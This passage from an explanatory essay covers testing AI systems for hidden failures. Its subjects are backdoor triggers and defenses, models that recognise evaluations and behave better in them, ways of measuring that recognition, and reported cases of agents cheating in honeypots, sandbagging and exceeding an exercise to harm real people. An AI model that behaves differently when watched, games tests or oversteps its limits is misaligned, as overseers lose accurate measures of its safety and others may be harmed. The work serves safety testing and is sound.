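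But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a weak tester may have none. Kaneko also tried to collect examples with an existing method that searches a model's internals for likely triggers. The rule in this experiment required a text to contain all of the chosen strings. The method worked well for one or two strings, needed more examples for three to eight, and mostly failed for ten. Even a tester who recovers a rule may be unable to trigger it, as the factoring example shows.

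The model in that example might also work out its own trigger instead of learning it from labelled examples. Hubinger imagines a model that aims to behave differently after training and finds a condition that no tester can produce. Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule this out, though Hubinger gives no example of it happening. The model would have to reason about its own training and be able to tell, or guess, when it is being tested.

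ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic backdoor. But it also argues that a harmful rule could stay hidden without any cryptography, because people already find most trained networks very hard to understand. This is a good reason to doubt that inspection will find every trigger, but it isn't evidence that ordinarily trained models contain triggers that nobody can produce.

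### Testing without the trigger

A tester who can't produce an input that triggers a failure may be able to describe one. Christiano proposed letting testers use such descriptions, which he calls pseudo-inputs. For example, a tester could describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" and then ask how the model would behave on an input that fits that description.

Not every description is fair. "An input that makes the model misbehave" would condemn almost any model. Hubinger therefore suggests weighting each description by how likely it is to come true:

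risk = chance that such an input appears × chance that the model then misbehaves

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of receiving the factors of RSA-2048 during use, and a 99% chance of misbehaving if it does. The risk of misbehavior is about 20%, although nobody has seen the model fail. The hard part is estimating the 99% without running the model on a real example, which requires some way of understanding what happens inside the model.

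With white-box access, a tester might skip the input and change the model's internal activity to what it would be if the factors had appeared. Angell and colleagues changed internal activity in a similar way to make harmful replies more common. A strong enough change can make any model misbehave, so the tester has to be careful. The change might also activate a harmless part of the model, such as one that predicts what a dishonest opponent would do.

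A tester who could read a model's internal activity might find signs of a hidden failure without triggering it. A model that misbehaves only on a trigger has to check for that trigger, so the check should run on ordinary inputs too, even though it always comes out negative. If the model would misbehave skilfully, it must also have developed those skills during training. Nobody can yet find such signs reliably in large models, and the check could be spread over many parts of the network, which would make it harder to detect.

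Developers could also try to catch the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. An attacker makes a backdoored copy of a function that differs from the original on very few inputs, including a randomly chosen trigger. A defender then receives either the original with an ordinary input or the copy with the trigger, and must say which pair it received.

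ARC explains how a defender with unlimited computing power can detect inputs on which a suspect model misbehaves. The defender trains several new models to imitate the suspect model, using small samples of its answers. These samples will probably miss the rare inputs that trigger the misbehavior. If most of the new models answer the current input differently from the suspect model, the defender raises an alarm. For neural networks, this works if the share of inputs on which the suspect model misbehaves is much smaller than roughly one divided by the number of parameters.

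Under certain cryptographic assumptions, the attacker can build a backdoor that leaves any defender with realistic computing power doing almost no better than guessing. ARC also doubts that the imitation method would work on a model that chooses its own trigger, because the trigger would no longer be random and the new models might develop the same problem.

With the secret key used to create the attacker's backdoor, the defender could easily detect it. By analogy, the record of how a model was trained may reveal problems that are hard to detect from its finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan based on this idea. ARC hopes to track the structure that training adds to a network and use it to estimate how often the network will fail catastrophically, without needing an example of failure.

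So far, ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks from their weights. When the weights and inputs are random, it is more efficient on average than running the network on samples. Trained networks are much harder because training adds structure that the method doesn't account for. The researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to use such structure.

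## Agents that can tell they are being tested

Random testing, guided search and trained adversaries all depend on the target behaving in a test as it would in use. A parser does, because it applies the same rules to a file regardless of who sends it. But a capable agent may notice signs that a task is a test and act differently. If it does, real use can itself trigger failures, and testers can only imitate real use.

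### Cues in cheap tests

Suppose an outside tester sends the bank's loan agent thousands of generated applications. The applicants have names like Jane Sample, earn round sums and have never contacted the bank. The simulated credit service gives one applicant a different date of birth from the one on the form, because the tester's tools don't share a database. Each shortcut saves money but gives the agent a cue that the case isn't real. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) recommends realistic tool responses and data for this reason.

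Other cues come from the features that make a test useful. The calendar grammar can generate a request for a three-hour interview at 2:30 in the morning on 29 February, with an instruction to tell nobody else. Strange inputs are good at exposing faults in ordinary software, but an agent may well question why anyone would send them. Many safety tests are also honeypots, scenarios that give the agent an obvious chance to misbehave, which few real tasks do.

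An agent that suspects it is being tested can change its behavior. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that underperform on tests of dangerous abilities and models that present themselves as safer than they are. The agent need not plan this change, since training may have made it more careful on tasks that look like tests.

### What the tester sees

Let *p* be the agent's failure rate in cases it takes for real, *q* its failure rate in cases it takes for tests, and *r* the share of tests it recognises. The tester sees a failure rate of

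*rq* + (1 − *r*)*p*

An agent might fail in 5% of real cases but in only 0.1% of cases it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the tester will measure a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, less than an eighth of the real rate.

| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate the tester sees | Tests for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 60 |
| 50% | 2.55% | 120 |
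| 90% | 0.59% | 510 |
| 99% | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |

A tester who wants only one failure can still find it by running more tests, but bounding the failure rate is harder. An agent that recognises 90% of tests has a 17% chance of passing 300 in a row, and a tester using the rule of three would then put its failure rate below 1%.

When the agent recognizes 90% of tests, about 85% of the failures the tester sees come from the 10% of tests that the agent mistakes for real cases. A few convincing tests can therefore reveal as many failures as a large number of unconvincing ones.

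This calculation assumes that the agent never mistakes a real case for a test. If it also mistook 90% of real cases for tests, it would fail in 0.59% of real cases too, and the tester's figure would be correct. An agent that suspects a test everywhere therefore misleads a tester much less than one that can tell tests from real use. Ivanov, who designs alignment tests (checks of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), makes the same point and regards constant suspicion as an acceptable by-product.

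### How researchers measure test recognition

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 read transcripts of alignment tests. It could recognize them as tests and often identified their exact purpose.

Researchers can also have a judge model look for remarks about testing in the target's written reasoning. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks, such as a comment that a request might be a test, and scores confident ones higher. Using a judge takes little computing, but it misses a model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour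 are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

With white-box access, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models, using prompts from tests and prompts from ordinary use. It measured how often a probe scored a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was above 0.7 in every model at the best layer, but far from perfect.

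More capable models seem to be better at recognizing tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared open models of different sizes from several families, including the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Their ability to detect tests increased with size, following a power law. These models are much less capable than current frontier agents, so the curve is weak evidence of how fast the ability is growing in frontier agents.

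Anthropic's own audits give a more recent comparison. In these audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document Anthropic published about the model's abilities and risks:

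| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

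The two figures are compatible because a model can consider the possibility of a test in nearly every case and let it affect a choice in fewer than half. Neither figure gives the rate at which Mythos 5.2 suspects a test during ordinary work, so neither can supply the *r* in the formula or show how well the model distinguishes tests from ordinary work.

### Mentioning a test, believing in it and acting on it

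A model's belief that it is being tested distorts the measured failure rate only if it changes the model's behaviour. A model may mention testing without believing it is being tested, and it may believe this and still act as it otherwise would.

Changes in how a model refuses requests can make it mention testing more often. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about testing than Claude Opus 4.6 did. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the system card, Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them, with little change in how it reasoned about tests.

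Probes come closer to measuring what the model believes, but they have a similar problem. If most test prompts are multiple-choice questions and most ordinary prompts are conversational requests, a probe can separate them by format alone. The model can represent that difference in format without having concluded anything about who sent the prompts.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. In one, reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. In the other, the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it varied independently. Frequent mentions of being tested are therefore poor evidence that a test result is wrong.

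Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on an experiment in which researchers suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes tests from conversations. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved moderately more often. Suppressing other signals, including random ones, had much smaller effects, so the change probably wasn't just damage from tampering with the model. This is good evidence that recognising tests was making the model look somewhat safer than it was.

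peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, intervened without any internal access. The test was a honeypot in which agents often took a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
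| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The lower rate may not mean that Fable 5.2 is more honest, because it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding the kind of shortcut a honeypot offers. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the before-and-after comparison used a single environment.

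### When tests make an agent look worse

Recognizing a test can also make an agent fail more often. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. It compared each model's decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests.

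The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For example, if the loan agent found an unsigned form in real use, it would ask the applicant to sign. But if it wrongly guesses that a test measures whether it can finish without help, it may carry on without the signature and fail.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but naming the correct objective or a false one changed it substantially, in opposite directions.

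This may explain why one added sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. An agent told that a benchmark "measures agent behaviour" learns part of the objective as well as that it is being tested. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, and Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to the same words.

An agent can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and an exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the agent went beyond the exercise in 9 of the 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

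*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The agent frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief in a simulation is therefore a poor excuse for what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation.

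Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognised the evaluation. Either would lower the failure rate in tests, so the lower rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

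### Replaying real tasks

A tester can avoid many artificial cues by reusing real work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes OpenAI's method, in which researchers take recent conversations with users, remove identifying details, keep the opening fixed and have the new model continue from there. The names, history and untidiness come from real users.

The main drawback is limited access to the data. OpenAI argues that evidence from real use is less likely to be distorted by agents recognizing a test, but acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. The bank's engineers could replay last year's applications, but an outside tester without access to them could not, even with a better model and more computing power.

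Replay is also harder with agents than with chatbots. If the new agent looks up a record that the old one never requested, the logs contain no reply, and the tester has to invent one. An inconsistency in that reply may reveal the test to the agent. Replayed tasks are ordinary tasks, so finding rare failures takes as many runs as it does in random testing.

### Making scenarios more realistic

A tester without real data can put more work into making each scenario convincing. In the earlier example, a test that the agent never recognised would reveal a failure 5% of the time, about 8.5 times as often as the cheap test. If each run of the agent costs $1 and the cheap scenario costs almost nothing, the tester could spend up to about $7.50 on each convincing scenario and still pay less per failure found.

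Ivanov reports making a set of alignment tests, called LURE, indistinguishable from production data, which suggests that an individual researcher can remove many of the obvious cues. But a more capable model may still recognize a test that a weaker one can't distinguish from real use. A weak tester who checks realism with a small model will tend to miss the cues that only the stronger target can detect.

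Asking the target whether it suspects a test doesn't fully solve this, because it may not report its suspicions. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that any substitute measure, such as a probe, needs checking against deployment data. A tester with plenty of that data could replay real tasks instead.

### Comparing runs with and without cues

The most accessible remedy for a weak tester is to run the same scenario with and without an added cue and compare the failure rates, which requires only black-box access. For an effect as large as the one on Fable 5.2, about 30 runs in each condition give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At $1 a run, the comparison costs about $60.

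A large difference is strong evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on the cue. Finding no difference is much harder to interpret, because the agent may already have recognised the test without the added cue. In the worked example, adding an unmistakable cue would lower the observed failure rate only from 0.59% to 0.1%. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 2,200 runs in each condition, and the tester would still not have seen the 5% rate.

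The tester could try to calculate the real rate by rearranging the formula:

*p* = (observed rate − *rq*) / (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 90%, the formula correctly returns 5%. If the tester estimates *r* at 85%, it returns 3.4%, and at 95% it returns 9.9%. The higher the recognition rate, the more a small error in *r* changes the result, and none of the ways of measuring recognition is precise enough to prevent such errors. The formula also assumes that the tests the agent fails to recognise are otherwise typical.

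Suppressing the internal signal, as Anthropic did, lets a tester do without a scenario free of cues. But it requires white-box access, and the tester can't be sure the whole signal has been suppressed. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognise a test, which would make outside testing with black-box access less informative over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.
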